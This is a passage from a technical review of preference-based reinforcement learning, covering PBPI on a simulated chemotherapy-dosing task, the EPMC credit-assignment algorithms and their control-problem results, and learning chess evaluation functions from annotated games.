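To reduce the average tumour size to 1.99 with constant doses, a clinic could give a dose of 0.7 to 46% of its patients and 0.4 to the others. The average toxicity would then be 2.04, compared with 1.28 for the learned policy. The learned policy is therefore also outside the convex hull, although this calculation uses the final toxicity instead of the peak. Its survival rate is higher than that of any constant dose. Any reasonable method that adapts the dose might do equally well, since the constant policies keep treating patients whose tumours have gone.

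Xu and colleagues later made the missing comparison. They ran each method with ten random seeds and report the following survival rates, with standard deviations:

| Method | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| Random doses | 17.8% ± 0.9 |
| Always 0.4 | 19.9% ± 0.6 |
| PBPI | 21.8% ± 0.6 |
| Rewards of the 2009 kind | 18.8% ± 5.8 |
| 1 for survival, −1 for death | 27.0% ± 3.0 |
| Reward learned from comparisons of survival | 31.5% ± 1.4 |

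These rates can be compared with each other but not with the 2009 rates, because a constant dose of 0.4 saves only about half as many patients here. On average, PBPI does better than learning from rewards like those used in 2009, which gives results that vary widely between runs. This supports the complaint about hand-set scores. But PBPI is only 2 percentage points better than a constant dose of 0.4, and it is 5 points worse than learning from the simplest numerical reward. Part of that 5-point gap may come from the learning algorithms, because the three reward-based methods in the table used policy gradients, which adjust a policy directly to increase its expected return.

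The simple reward avoids the problem of arbitrary numbers. If survival is worth a, death is worth −b, and p is the probability of survival, the expected return is p·a − (1 − p)·b. This increases with p for any positive a and b, so the best policy is the same whether death counts −1 or −60. The value of −60 is arbitrary only because Zhao and colleagues added it to scores for toxicity and tumour size.

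Xu and colleagues found that different values for survival and death worked best with different random seeds. Since these values don't affect which policy is best, the variation must come from the training process. A badly scaled reward can still make learning harder, but that is a different problem from deciding how much a life is worth.

Survival time is another numerical reward that doesn't require anyone to invent scores. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, describe how Zhao and colleagues used it in a 2011 design for a lung cancer trial. The program chooses a first treatment, a second treatment and when to start the second one, and the total reward is how long the patient lives. For patients who leave the study or are still alive when it ends, the learning method uses the fact that they lived at least until then.

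### Value judgements in the ranking

The three rules avoid numbers but still reflect judgments about what matters. Putting survival first means no reduction in side effects can make up for a death within the six months. Some patients with advanced cancer might disagree, especially if the treatment keeping them alive makes them very ill.

The second rule ignores how long a patient lived and how much they suffered. It makes dying in the first month and dying in the sixth after mild treatment incomparable, although most people would prefer the latter. Comparing survival times would distinguish between them but would still ignore side effects.

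PBPI also doesn't always put survival first when it chooses a dose, because the sign test gives every win the same weight. Suppose it compares two doses over ten pairs of trajectories. In nine pairs, the patient survives and the tumour disappears with either dose, but the lower dose causes slightly less toxicity. In the tenth, the patient survives only with the higher dose. The lower dose wins nine to one, so PBPI prefers it. A death therefore counts no more than slightly higher toxicity, whereas the 2009 scores gave death far more weight than anything else.

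Xu and colleagues had a related problem with incomparable pairs of trajectories. When they left these pairs out, the learned reward function gave one trajectory a 75% chance of being preferred even where both patients had died, and survival rates were poor. Labelling the pairs as ties raised survival to more than 30%. A tie seems harmless for two deaths if only survival matters, but for two survivors it would treat one patient's smaller tumour and the other's lower toxicity as equally valuable. The separate scores that Drago and colleagues proposed in 2026 avoid this.

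### Keeping several goals apart

Fürnkranz and colleagues write that standard reinforcement learning cannot be applied if some outcomes are incomparable, which is true of methods that need a single reward. However, tumour size and toxicity are already numbers, and the only difficulty is combining them. Multi-objective reinforcement learning handles such problems by giving each goal its own reward. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe it as a special case of their framework and expect its specialized algorithms to be more effective where they apply.

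Such algorithms already existed for medical data. In 2010, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy published efficient methods for learning with several reward functions when continuous measurements describe the patient's condition. One of their algorithms finds every action that no other action dominates. A doctor and patient could choose among these treatments, whereas PBPI always selects a single dose.

Weighting the goals and adding them up is simpler, but the result depends on the weights. When Xu and colleagues tried 37 combinations of weights for survival, peak toxicity and final tumour size, some produced policies with small tumours or low toxicity but few survivors. Rewards learned from comparisons gave the highest survival rates in that test, although they improved either toxicity or tumour size at the expense of the other.

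### From simulated to real patients

PBPI needs a simulator that can be reset, which rules out running it on real patients. If each of the 1,000 training patients provides one sample state, a round of PBPI requires at least 40,000 simulated courses of treatment. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 courses in total, one per patient, with random doses. Their patients were also simulated, but their method could use data from a real trial in which doctors assign doses at random within safe limits. This is a substantial advantage over PBPI for medical use, although their method needs a numerical reward.

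Simulation is still common in this field. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, a recent review, describes programs that adjust chemotherapy doses for simulated patients and others that use simulated tumours to plan radiotherapy schedules that reduce toxicity while keeping the tumour under control. According to the review, reinforcement learning is less mature in cancer care than other kinds of machine learning, and its clinical use will depend on reliable simulators, safety-focused trials and careful off-policy evaluation, which uses the records of patients who received other treatments to estimate how well a new policy would work.

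## Monte Carlo variants that assign credit within a trajectory

Preference-based policy iteration uses each pair of rollouts only to compare their first actions, even though a rollout on the pendulum problem can last 1,500 steps under a good policy. Wirth and Fürnkranz point out in their survey that the method therefore needs a great many preferences.

Their two 2013 algorithms also learn from later decisions. *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback*, published in October, treats all these decisions as equally likely to have made the difference. *EPMC* (every-visit preference Monte Carlo), presented at the Asian Conference on Machine Learning, uses trajectory lengths to estimate which decisions mattered more. In 2017, Wirth put both algorithms into a common framework and called them the *probabilistic* and *numeric* versions of EPMC.

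### Why ordinary rollouts are not enough

When rewards are numerical, *every-visit Monte Carlo* is an established way to learn from the later steps of a trajectory. *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?* (2026) gives the standard definition: for each state and action along a trajectory, the program calculates the return from that point on and uses it to update the action's estimated value.

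Suppose the delivery robot passes two junctions. It takes 6 minutes from the first junction to the second and 4 minutes from there to the office. The return is −10 from the first junction and −4 from the second, so one trip gives an estimate for each decision.

A preference provides much less information. Suppose a judge compares two trips and prefers the first:

| Trip | First junction | Second junction |
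|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Ramp | Left passage |
| Not preferred | Lift | Right passage |

The ramp may have saved five minutes and the left passage lost one, or the reverse. Working out which actions were responsible is called *temporal credit assignment*. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, add that this is especially hard when the trajectories start in different states, since one trip may be better only because it began closer to the office. They knew of no algorithm that could handle such preferences. Both versions of EPMC avoid the problem by comparing only trajectories that start in the same state.

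PBPI can't learn about the second junction from its existing rollouts when they follow a deterministic policy, because both rollouts take the same passage there. EPMC has to vary later actions as well, which makes each comparison less controlled.

### Dividing the credit equally

The probabilistic version considers the states that both trajectories visit. Let K be the number of these shared states, and call a shared state *decisive* if the action that trajectory τ₁ took there was better than the action that τ₂ took. The method makes three assumptions:

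- The reason for the preference lies in the shared states, provided that the agent acts optimally everywhere else.
- Before the comparison, each shared state is decisive with probability ½, independently of the others.
- If p of the K shared states are decisive, the judge prefers τ₁ with probability p/K.

The second assumption gives p a binomial distribution, and by symmetry the judge prefers τ₁ half the time. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each value of p once the judge has preferred τ₁:

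Pr(p | τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = (p/K) · C(K, p) · (½)^K / ½,

where C(K, p) is the number of ways to choose p states out of K. If p states are decisive, the chance that a particular one is among them is p/K. Multiplying by this and adding up over all p gives

Pr(a ≻ a′ | s, τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = (2/K²) · Σ p² · C(K, p) · (½)^K = (K + 1)/(2K),

because the average of p² under this binomial distribution is K(K + 1)/4.

The third assumption is equivalent to picking one shared state at random and using only that state to determine the winner. If τ₁ wins, the picked state must be decisive, while each of the others is still decisive with probability ½. A given state is picked with probability 1/K, so it is decisive with probability 1/K + (1 − 1/K)·½ = (K + 1)/(2K), as before.

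| Shared states (K) | Probability that the preferred trajectory's action was better | Comparisons needed to detect the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | About 23 |
| 10 | 0.55 | About 620 |
| 100 | 0.505 | About 62,000 |

The last column follows from the same model, in which the trajectory that takes the better action in a state wins with probability (K + 1)/(2K). The column shows how many comparisons a one-sided test at the 0.05 level needs for at least an 80% chance of detecting this advantage.

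With one shared state, the method gives the same result as PBPI. With K shared states, it divides the same amount of credit among them, since the amounts by which the probabilities exceed ½ always add up to ½. Each preference then provides information about K decisions at once, but the number of comparisons needed for any one decision grows roughly with the square of K. On long trajectories with many shared states, a single preference therefore provides almost no information about an individual action.

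How quickly the credit weakens depends on the third assumption, and other assumptions are also plausible. If the judge always preferred the trajectory that took the better action in most of the shared states, the probability for 101 shared states would be 0.54 instead of 0.505.

The method also divides credit equally when earlier evidence favors one of the decisions. A robot may have learned from many trips that the ramp is better than the lift but have no evidence about which of two passages is better. When the trip with the ramp and the left passage wins, the ramp explains much of the result, but the program assigns a probability of 0.75 to each decision. Wirth kept the prior probability at ½ because using the observed probabilities would have taken too long and caused numerical problems.

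To choose an action, the program has to combine the probabilities for pairs of actions. It uses a formula by Price and colleagues for the probability that action a is the best of k actions:

Pr(a | s) = 1 / (Σ 1/Pr(a ≻ a′ | s) − (k − 2)), summed over all other actions a′.

If the corridor beats the ramp with probability 0.6 and the lift with probability 0.75, its probability of being the best of the three is 1/(1.67 + 1.33 − 1) = 0.5. If the ramp beats the lift with probability 0.67, the formula gives ⅓ for the ramp and ⅙ for the lift. These values also measure the program's uncertainty about the order, which Wirth and colleagues consider useful for exploration.

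### Using length to set the credit

The numeric version assumes that each trajectory has a return, although the program never sees it. The return of the preferred trajectory is x times the return of the other:

R(τ₁) = x·R(τ₂).

If all rewards are positive, x is greater than 1. For two trajectories that start in the same state with actions a and a′, the *relative Q-value* of a over a′ is x − 1. For example, returns of 120 and 100 give x = 120/100 = 1.2 and a relative Q-value of 0.2, so the return for a is 20% higher.

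A preference doesn't give the value of x, so Wirth deliberately underestimates it by setting it to 1, which he interprets as "at least slightly better". For each pair of actions, the program also derives a second estimate from the comparison in the opposite order, which errs in the other direction, and averages the two.

To assign credit to later decisions, the numeric version assumes that rewards vary little along a trajectory. A trajectory with half its steps still to go then has about half its return still to come. Suppose that τ₁ has n₁ steps in total and m₁ steps left when it reaches a shared state, and that τ₂ has n₂ in total and m₂ left. Without discounting, the ratio of the two returns from that state onwards is approximately

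y = x · (m₁/n₁) / (m₂/n₂).

With a discount factor γ below 1, the program replaces the step count m with 1 − γ^(m+1) and the step count n with 1 − γ^(n+1). In either case, it records y − 1 as the relative Q-value of the two actions in that state.

On the pendulum problem, suppose the preferred trajectory lasts 200 steps and the other lasts 100. Both visit the same state after the same number of steps. The table shows the estimate with x = 1 and the true relative value, if every step earns a reward of 1:

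| Steps before the shared state | Share left, preferred trajectory | Share left, other trajectory | Estimated relative value | True relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 90% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 75% | 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 90 | 55% | 10% | 4.5 | 10 |

The estimates are too low because x is really 2, but they give most of the credit to the decision just before the shorter trajectory ended. This makes sense for a falling pole, which could still be saved at step 90, since the other trajectory went through the same state and lasted another 110 steps. The probabilistic version would give all three decisions the same credit.

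The estimate works less well in the starting state, where both trajectories have their whole return ahead of them. If x is exactly 1, the first actions get a relative value of 0, so a preference can count there only if x is slightly above 1. The same applies to two equally long trajectories that reach a shared state at the same step.

The program also discards any estimate that contradicts the preference, as a probable error. Suppose the 200-step trajectory reaches a state after 150 steps and the 100-step trajectory reaches it after 20. The shares of the trajectories remaining are 25% and 80%, so y is 0.31 and the program ignores the state. But the contradiction is real. The shorter trajectory lasted 80 steps from that state and the longer one only 50, so the shorter trajectory's action had the better outcome there, even though that trajectory was worse overall.

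Wirth argues that many tasks meet the assumption about rewards. It holds exactly when the goal is to find the shortest or longest trajectory, as in many planning and navigation problems. He also includes games in which only the final result earns a reward, but these don't fit the formula. Halfway through a game of chess, the whole reward is still to come, while the formula assumes that only half is. If a 30-move win and a 60-move loss share a position after move 10, the formula gives y = 0.8, and the program discards the comparison only because the win was quicker.

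A more basic objection is that the numeric version works best where preferences are least needed. If every step carries the same penalty, the number of steps determines the return. The designer also has to know whether the rewards are positive or negative, because that sets the direction of the inequalities. Someone who knows that each step carries a roughly constant penalty could give a conventional algorithm a reward of −1 per step.

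### Making trajectories meet

Both versions need trajectories that visit the same states and take different actions there. EPMC therefore changes how the program generates rollouts. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Choose one starting state and run a trajectory that explores throughout.
2. Run more trajectories from the same starting state, up to a total of n. Each follows the current best policy until it reaches a state that an earlier trajectory in this iteration has visited. There it uses an exploration rule to try a different action, and then continues in the same way.
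3. Ask for a preference between every pair of trajectories.
4. Convert each preference into estimates for the shared states and adjust the stored values accordingly.

The agent follows the best policy so far outside the shared states, which is meant to satisfy the assumption that it acts optimally there. This is a poor approximation early on, when that policy may still be bad. The first trajectory doesn't follow the best policy, so some of its mistakes may lie outside the shared states, but the program still assigns the credit or blame to the decisions inside them.

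The exploration rule is an adaptation of EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs may change in any way. With k actions, it chooses action a with probability

π(a | s) = η/k + (1 − η) · exp(η·G(a)/k) / Σ exp(η·G(b)/k), summed over all actions b.

The parameter η is between 0 and 1. G(a) is the sum of the action's estimated values from all iterations so far, each divided by the probability that the rule would have chosen the action at the time. This division compensates for the program having tried some actions less often.

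With three actions, η = 0.35 and totals of 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities are about 46%, 31% and 23%. No action's probability can fall below η/k, which is about 12% here. Wirth wanted exploration to continue because the agent has to learn the judge's preferences as well as how the environment behaves, and it may never do so if it settles on a policy early.

EPMC also keeps what it has learned in earlier iterations. Instead of starting each round with an empty training set, as PBPI does, it moves each stored value part of the way towards the latest estimate:

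new value = (1 − α)·old value + α·latest estimate.

With a learning rate α of 0.1, an old value keeps 35% of its weight after ten updates. So outdated preferences can mislead the program for a while, but the program doesn't need enough data in one iteration to learn a complete policy from scratch.

These changes also reduce the need for a simulator. PBPI must be able to start rollouts in any state it learns about, whereas EPMC can learn about states its trajectories pass through, so it only has to start several trajectories in the same state.

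### Results on three control problems

Wirth's 2017 experiments used the pendulum and mountain car problems, with three actions each, and a harder one, the *acrobot*, which is a pair of linked rods hanging from a fixed point. The program can turn only the joint between the rods and has to swing the free end above a certain height.

A program produced the preferences by comparing returns discounted by a factor of 0.98. Wirth divided each state variable's range into ten intervals. This gives 100 states for the pendulum and the mountain car, which have two variables, and 10,000 for the acrobot, which has four. He tried different numbers of trajectories per iteration and reported the median return over 100 runs.

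| Problem | Numeric version | Probabilistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Learned reliably with 2 trajectories per iteration; clearly better | Needed 6 |
| Mountain car | Learned with 2; slightly better final policy | Learned with 2; slightly faster |
| Acrobot | Learned with 2; clearly better | Needed 10 |

Both versions learned to solve all three problems, given enough preferences per iteration. The numeric version did much better on the pendulum and the acrobot, which Wirth takes as evidence that prior knowledge about the rewards is useful. But all three problems fit the numeric version's assumption perfectly, because the return depends only on the number of steps.

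For a fixed total number of preferences, the program usually learned more by updating its policy often than by collecting more preferences between updates. This may be partly because some preferences within an iteration can be inferred from others. Ten trajectories form 45 pairs, but if the judge is consistent, 22 well-chosen comparisons are always enough to rank all ten.

Frequent updates require more simulation. Collecting 900 preferences takes 1,800 trajectories with two trajectories per iteration, but only 200 with ten. Iterations with few trajectories are therefore the better choice if judgements are hard to obtain, and larger iterations may be better if trajectories are hard to obtain, for example because a real robot has to perform them.

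The amount of exploration, set by η, also mattered. The numeric version worked best with η at around 0.35 on the pendulum and the mountain car and around 0.6 on the acrobot, and extreme values made learning slower or less reliable. The probabilistic version was almost unaffected by η on the mountain car. With two trajectories per iteration, it did poorly on the pendulum and the acrobot whatever the value of η.

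Wirth chose η and the other settings by trying 1,000 combinations and measuring the returns. Someone with only human judgements couldn't do this, because even at 300 judgements per combination, the search would take 300,000, far more than the algorithm saves.

### Counting the comparisons

Wirth compares EPMC with PBPI by counting the trajectory preferences that each needs per iteration. With three actions, PBPI has three pairs of actions in each state. If it uses at least ten sample states and ten rollouts per action, as in the 2012 experiments, it needs at least 10·3·10 = 300 preferences. EPMC needs n(n − 1)/2 for n trajectories:

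| Method | Trajectories per iteration | Preferences per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| PBPI, all three actions | 300 | 300 |
| PBPI, two random actions per state | 200 | 100 |
| EPMC, n = 2 | 2 | 1 |
| EPMC, n = 6 | 6 | 15 |
| EPMC, n = 10 | 10 | 45 |

An iteration of EPMC achieves less than an iteration of PBPI because EPMC only adjusts an existing policy. The total number of preferences is therefore a better measure than the number of iterations. According to Wirth, PBPI would complete only one iteration with the number of preferences that EPMC needs to learn the pendulum or mountain car task, so he didn't plot the two methods against each other.

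This is a large difference, but it comes from a calculation rather than a direct test. The calculation doesn't show how good PBPI's policy would be after that first iteration, or whether PBPI could work with fewer rollouts. In their survey, Wirth and Fürnkranz had called PBPI and their probabilistic method "not directly comparable", since PBPI generalizes across states while their method stores separate values for each state.

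Because EPMC needs fewer preferences, Wirth concludes that credit assignment makes preference-based learning substantially faster. That may be true, but EPMC also explores selectively, keeps old information and updates its policy after a handful of trajectories. Any of these changes could reduce the number of preferences needed, even if EPMC didn't assign credit to later decisions. To separate the effects, one could keep these changes but let EPMC learn only about the first action, with a new starting state in each iteration. Wirth doesn't report such a test.

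Some form of credit assignment was necessary in the pendulum and acrobot experiments, though, because every trajectory began in the same position (the pole upright for the pendulum, the rods hanging down for the acrobot). A program that learned only about the first action would never have learned what to do in any other position.

### How much numerical rewards would help

Both the 2013 paper and the 2017 experiments compare EPMC with SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns from numerical rewards. After each step, SARSA updates the value of the action it took, using the reward and the estimated value of its next action.

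According to the abstract of *EPMC*, its numeric version was somewhat slower than SARSA(λ), a variant of SARSA that passes each reward back over several earlier steps, but its final policies were almost as good or better. In 2017, however, SARSA did better on all three problems for the same number of trajectories, by a large margin on the pendulum, a smaller one on the acrobot and a slight one on the mountain car.

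These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a method can learn more slowly and still end up with a good policy. The amount of tuning also affects the comparison. In 2017, Wirth first tried 625 combinations of settings for SARSA, and on the mountain car he had to try another 625 before it beat EPMC. He takes this as a sign that SARSA can be harder to tune, but he tried 1,000 combinations for each version of EPMC from the start.

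SARSA also receives far more feedback. It gets 500 rewards in a 500-step trajectory, while a preference only indicates which of two trajectories was better. Coming close to SARSA on the mountain car is therefore a good result for EPMC, although the rewards there are so uniform that most add little information.

To find out what information is lost by using preferences, Wirth also gave the numeric version the exact value of x for each pair of trajectories. These *graded* preferences include the size of the difference, which ordinary *binary* preferences omit, but they improved the results only slightly on all three problems. Wirth concludes that the main disadvantage of preferences is the lack of feedback on individual steps, and that the missing size matters much less.

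The three problems are a weak test of the second part of this conclusion. The numeric version already uses trajectory lengths, which on these problems determine how much better one trajectory is than another. The program could therefore recover much of the missing information without being given x. Graded preferences should help more when trajectories of similar length can have very different returns.

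### When rewards vary

Wirth tested this situation in a small grid of five by five squares, where the agent had to get from the upper left corner to the lower right. He drew the penalties for the steps from a normal distribution, so some routes were cheaper than others. The table shows how far the numeric version's policy fell short of the best policy found by SARSA:

| Standard deviation, as a share of the mean penalty | Mean −10, binary | Mean −10, graded | Mean −50, binary | Mean −50, graded |
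|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 10.2% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 33% | 16.4% | 11.7% | 17.1% | 11.5% |

The loss depends mainly on how much the penalties vary relative to their average. When the penalties had a mean of −50 and a standard deviation of 1, the loss was 0.3%. Wirth describes the decline as graceful, with substantial losses only under extreme violations of the assumption.

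If the agent can't move diagonally, there are 70 shortest routes, all with eight steps. Length therefore rules out detours but doesn't show which of these 70 has the lowest total penalty. Graded preferences also helped more here than on the three control problems. With the most variable penalties, they reduced the loss by about 5 percentage points, or nearly a third. Binary feedback is thus a minor limitation when length is a good guide to the return, but it matters more in other cases.

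The grid is also an easy test because even a careless choice among the shortest routes avoids a detour. In the cancer simulation, a single month can determine whether the patient lives, and every treatment the patient survives has the same length. The numeric version would have little basis for deciding which month mattered most.

### Noisy judges and states that never recur

The computed preferences were also free of the mistakes people make when judging trajectories. PBPI's sign test partly protects it against such mistakes, but EPMC has no such test, so it spreads a mistaken judgement over all the shared states.

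Under the assumptions of the probabilistic version, with ten shared states, a judge who is wrong 20% of the time lowers a better action's chance of winning from 55% to 53%. Detecting the advantage then takes about 1,700 comparisons instead of about 620. Averaging over many updates can still correct these errors, but doing so reduces the savings.

A more serious restriction is that both versions learn only from states that occur in more than one trajectory. In a problem with continuous positions and speeds, two trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state after the start. Wirth divides the variables into intervals, which makes states recur but also treats different situations as identical. For example, a pole falling slowly and one falling slightly faster may count as the same state, even if only one can still be saved.

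Finer intervals reduce this error but make shared states rarer. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of variables, and six variables with ten intervals each would give a million states. The program stores a value for each state and each ordered pair of actions, so the acrobot, with three actions, needs 60,000 values.

Unlike EPMC's table, PBPI's neural networks can apply what they learn in one state to similar ones, although Wirth and colleagues note that this generalization can introduce approximation errors. Replacing the table with a neural network would let EPMC generalize too, but it would still need shared states to obtain its training data. Comparing actions from states that are merely similar would require a similarity measure designed for each problem.

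Wirth kept the tables so that he could study credit assignment without the effects of generalization. In his later work, he used learned reward functions, which can score states that no earlier trajectory has visited.

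## Learning from human chess annotations

A program made the comparisons in all the PBPI and EPMC experiments. To learn from human judgements, the Darmstadt researchers turned to chess, which Fürnkranz and colleagues had used as their opening example of feedback without numbers. Strong players have published comments on chess games for centuries, and many use a standard set of symbols that a program can read without interpreting any text.

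### Symbols for moves and positions

Annotators grade moves with one set of symbols and positions with another:

| Move symbol | Meaning | Position symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| !! | Very good | +− | White has a decisive advantage |
| ! | Good | ± | White has a moderate advantage |
| !? | Interesting | +/= | White has a slight advantage |
| ?! | Dubious | = | Equal chances |
| ? | Poor | =/+ | Black has a slight advantage |
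| ?? | Very poor | ∓ | Black has a moderate advantage |
| | | −+ | Black has a decisive advantage |

Another symbol, ∞, marks a position as unclear and is not ranked with the others. The symbols also don't show how much better one position is than another. A position marked ± is better for White than one marked +/=, but neither symbol stands for a particular chance of winning.

No single ranking covers both move symbols and position symbols, because a move symbol compares a move with the alternatives in the same position, while a position symbol shows which player is better off. The only move that avoids immediate defeat may deserve !!, even though the position after it is still bad. A player who overlooks a forced checkmate may get a ? and still have a winning position. A program that combined the two scales would therefore learn to rate some bad positions as good.

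### Why policy iteration did not fit

PBPI needs new comparisons in every round, but annotations cover only the positions and moves that the annotators chose, and the program cannot request more. Fürnkranz and colleagues considered this the main obstacle. They suggested combining the annotations with comparisons from rollouts, but rollouts with imperfect policies are much less reliable in chess than in games like Go. For example, a queen sacrifice may force checkmate in five moves, but only if the player finds all five. If a weak policy plays the rest of the game, the sacrifice usually loses, so the rollouts rank a quieter move higher.

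PBPI's action preferences hold only for the current policy, whereas annotators normally judge a move on the assumption that both sides play well afterwards, so their preferences stay valid as the program improves. The researchers could therefore collect all the preferences once and fit a single model to them, without policy iteration.

### From ranking moves to scoring positions

*First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2012) also changed the model to score positions instead of ranking actions. Every chess move leads to exactly one new position, so a preference between two moves is also a preference between the two resulting positions. In the paper's example, an annotator marks three replies by Black with ?!, ? and ??, which gives three pairwise preferences. The program scores positions from White's point of view, so it reverses preferences between Black's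 moves. Black's worst move, marked ??, therefore leads to the best of the three positions for White.

Wirth said he made this conversion so that he could treat move and position symbols in the same way. It also avoids training a separate model for each pair of actions, which PBPI's label ranker requires. Chess has 1,792 possible moves from one square to another, not counting the choice of piece when a pawn promotes, so PBPI would need about 1.6 million models.

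The new model is an *evaluation function*, which gives each position s a numerical score:

U(s) = w₁·f₁(s) + w₂·f₂(s) + … + w₁₆·f₁₆(s)

The 16 features f describe the position, for example the difference in material (the total value of each side's pieces), the safety of the kings and the pieces under attack. They come from Cuckoo, an open-source chess engine whose own evaluation function is also a weighted sum. The learning program only has to find the weights w. For each preference sᵢ ≻ sᵢ′, a support vector machine tries to make the score of sᵢ at least 1 higher than that of sᵢ′. It minimizes

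½·‖w‖² + C·Σ ξᵢ, where ξᵢ = max(0, 1 − (U(sᵢ) − U(sᵢ′))).

The penalty ξᵢ measures how far the scores are from satisfying preference i, and C sets how much these penalties matter compared with keeping the weights small.

Suppose an annotator prefers a position in which White has given up a pawn for an attack. Compared with the alternative, its material feature is 1 lower and its threat feature is 2 higher. With weights of 1 for material and 0.25 for threats, the preferred position scores 0.5 less, and the penalty is 1.5. The program can remove the penalty by raising the threat weight to 1, or by lowering the material weight to 0.5 and raising the threat weight to 0.75.

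The engine uses these scores to look several moves ahead, assuming that the opponent will choose the replies that are worst for the engine. This requires comparing positions that arise from different sequences of moves, which a ranking of the moves in one position doesn't allow. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland point out in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance* that the basic search still depends only on which of two positions is better, not on their exact scores. The Darmstadt researchers had thus stopped ranking actions, but their numerical function still served mainly to order positions.

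### The first tournament

The annotations came from Mega Database 2012, a commercial collection of more than 5 million games. Wirth and Fürnkranz found 86,767 annotated games with 1.67 million annotated moves. Only moves with an annotated alternative in the same position could be used, leaving about 190,000 move preferences. Fewer than 0.2% of the preferences directly contradicted each other, but a direct contradiction can appear only if annotators mark the same alternatives.

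The researchers trained evaluation functions on between 5% and 100% of this data and put the learned weights into Cuckoo. These players competed against the original engine and a version with random weights. Every pair played 100 games in each of three tournaments. The results are in Elo, the standard chess rating, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

| Weights | Elo rating |
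|---|---|
| Random | 2,332 ± 32 |
| Learned from move preferences | Roughly 2,520 to 2,640 |
| Original | 2,966 ± 43 |

A player rated 2,640 should score about 85% against random weights but only 13% against the original engine. Apart from an outlier at 5%, more data produced stronger players. The annotations therefore contained useful information, but the learned weights were far worse than those the engine's programmer had chosen.

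Wirth and Fürnkranz also tested how often different models put two positions in the same order as the annotators, where guessing would be right half the time. The support vector machine agreed with the annotators on 65.1% of the preferences held out from training. Cuckoo's original weights scored 66.2%, although nobody had fitted them to these annotations. Both functions are weighted sums of the same features, so the training method could have produced these better weights but did not find them.

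A neural network reached 68.7%, so a non-linear function could fit the annotations somewhat better. The researchers didn't try the network in the engine because it would have taken much longer to evaluate each position, leaving less time to look ahead.

### Millions of position preferences

Position symbols provide far more comparisons than move symbols because a program can compare any two positions in a game if their symbols differ. In *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases*, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2014) obtained 5.05 million position preferences from the same games, or about 58 per game, compared with two move preferences per game. They didn't compare positions from different games because one annotator may call an advantage decisive where another would call it moderate.

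An annotator often adds a sequence of moves to explain a judgement, and the symbol then usually applies to the position at the end of that sequence. Wirth compared four ways of choosing the position in 12 tournaments. Following the annotator's moves to the end came first every time with the 16 features. The worst method started from the position right after the annotated move and let the engine play out any pending captures. According to Wirth, the first tournament used this method, so its results probably understate the value of annotations.

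Players trained on position preferences were much stronger than those trained on move preferences, and combining the two did not help further. This doesn't show that position symbols are more informative, because even the smallest set of position preferences (500,000) was more than twice as large as the full set of move preferences. Move preferences are also harder to learn from, since two positions that differ by a single move often have similar features.

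With 16 features, increasing the position preferences from 500,000 to 5.05 million made little difference. An evaluation function with 650 features kept improving with more data but remained weaker overall. Neither version matched the original engine. The ratings from these tournaments cannot be compared with those of 2012, because Elo measures strength only relative to other players in the same pool.

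### Positions too obvious to annotate

The learned weights showed one likely cause of the shortfall. In the table, 1 stands for the original weight of each feature, and the weights are scaled so that their absolute values average 1 in each version:

| Feature | Original | Position preferences | With lopsided positions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material difference | 1 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Pieces under attack | 1 | 2.84 | 2.65 |
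| King safety | 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Squares the queens stand on | 1 | 1.35 | 0.55 |

Relative to material, attacks on pieces counted about 22 times as much as in the original engine. Wirth and Fürnkranz suggest that annotators concentrate on interesting positions. Few annotators would point out that a player who has simply lost a queen is losing, but they do comment on queen sacrifices, so a program may be trained on many examples in which the side without a queen is doing well.

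To correct this, the researchers took positions that annotators had marked as decisive and removed a random piece, other than a king or pawn, from the losing side. They assumed the new position was even worse for that side. This added 3.41 million preferences. With the 16 features, players trained on the larger set always beat those trained without the additions. The weight for material rose from 0.13 to 0.34, still only about a third of its original value. The weight for the queens' squares fell well below its original value, perhaps because removing pieces at random produces unrealistic positions.

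The improvement supports the explanation, but it didn't come from human judgements alone. About 40% of the position preferences in the enlarged set were artificial and reflected the researchers' own knowledge that losing a piece is bad.

They also tried adding 480,000 preferences based on the positions in which players resigned. These should also have been clear examples of lost positions, but the ratings fell, though by less than the margin of error. One possible reason is that players sometimes resign because checkmate is unavoidable even though material is equal. Such positions give a misleading impression of how much material matters.

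### Disagreement between the annotators and the engine

Wirth then checked how often Cuckoo's original evaluation function put two positions in the same order as the annotators:

| Symbols of the two positions | Same order |
|---|---|
| Slight advantage for White, slight advantage for Black | 61% |
| Moderate advantage for White, moderate advantage for Black | 73% |
| Decisive advantage for White, decisive advantage for Black | 83% |
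| Decisive advantage for White, moderate advantage for White | 69% |

Average agreement was 70%, rising to 82% with the artificial preferences included. These figures imply that the evaluation function agreed with almost all the artificial preferences. Those preferences may therefore have helped by reducing the proportion of disagreements as well as by supplying missing examples.

Wirth treats the disagreements as noise in the human preferences. The support vector machine handles noise poorly because its penalty grows in proportion to the size of a violation, so a few badly violated preferences can have a large influence. He replaced this penalty with a model in which a preference is correct with probability

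1 / (1 + exp(−m·d)),

where d is the score of the preferred position minus that of the other, and m controls how quickly the probability changes. If m is 1, the probability is 50% for equal scores, 73% for a difference of 1 and 95% for a difference of 3. The model therefore expects more mistakes between similar positions, which fits the pattern in the table. It produced a substantially stronger player in a tournament with 200 games per pairing, but the original engine remained ahead.

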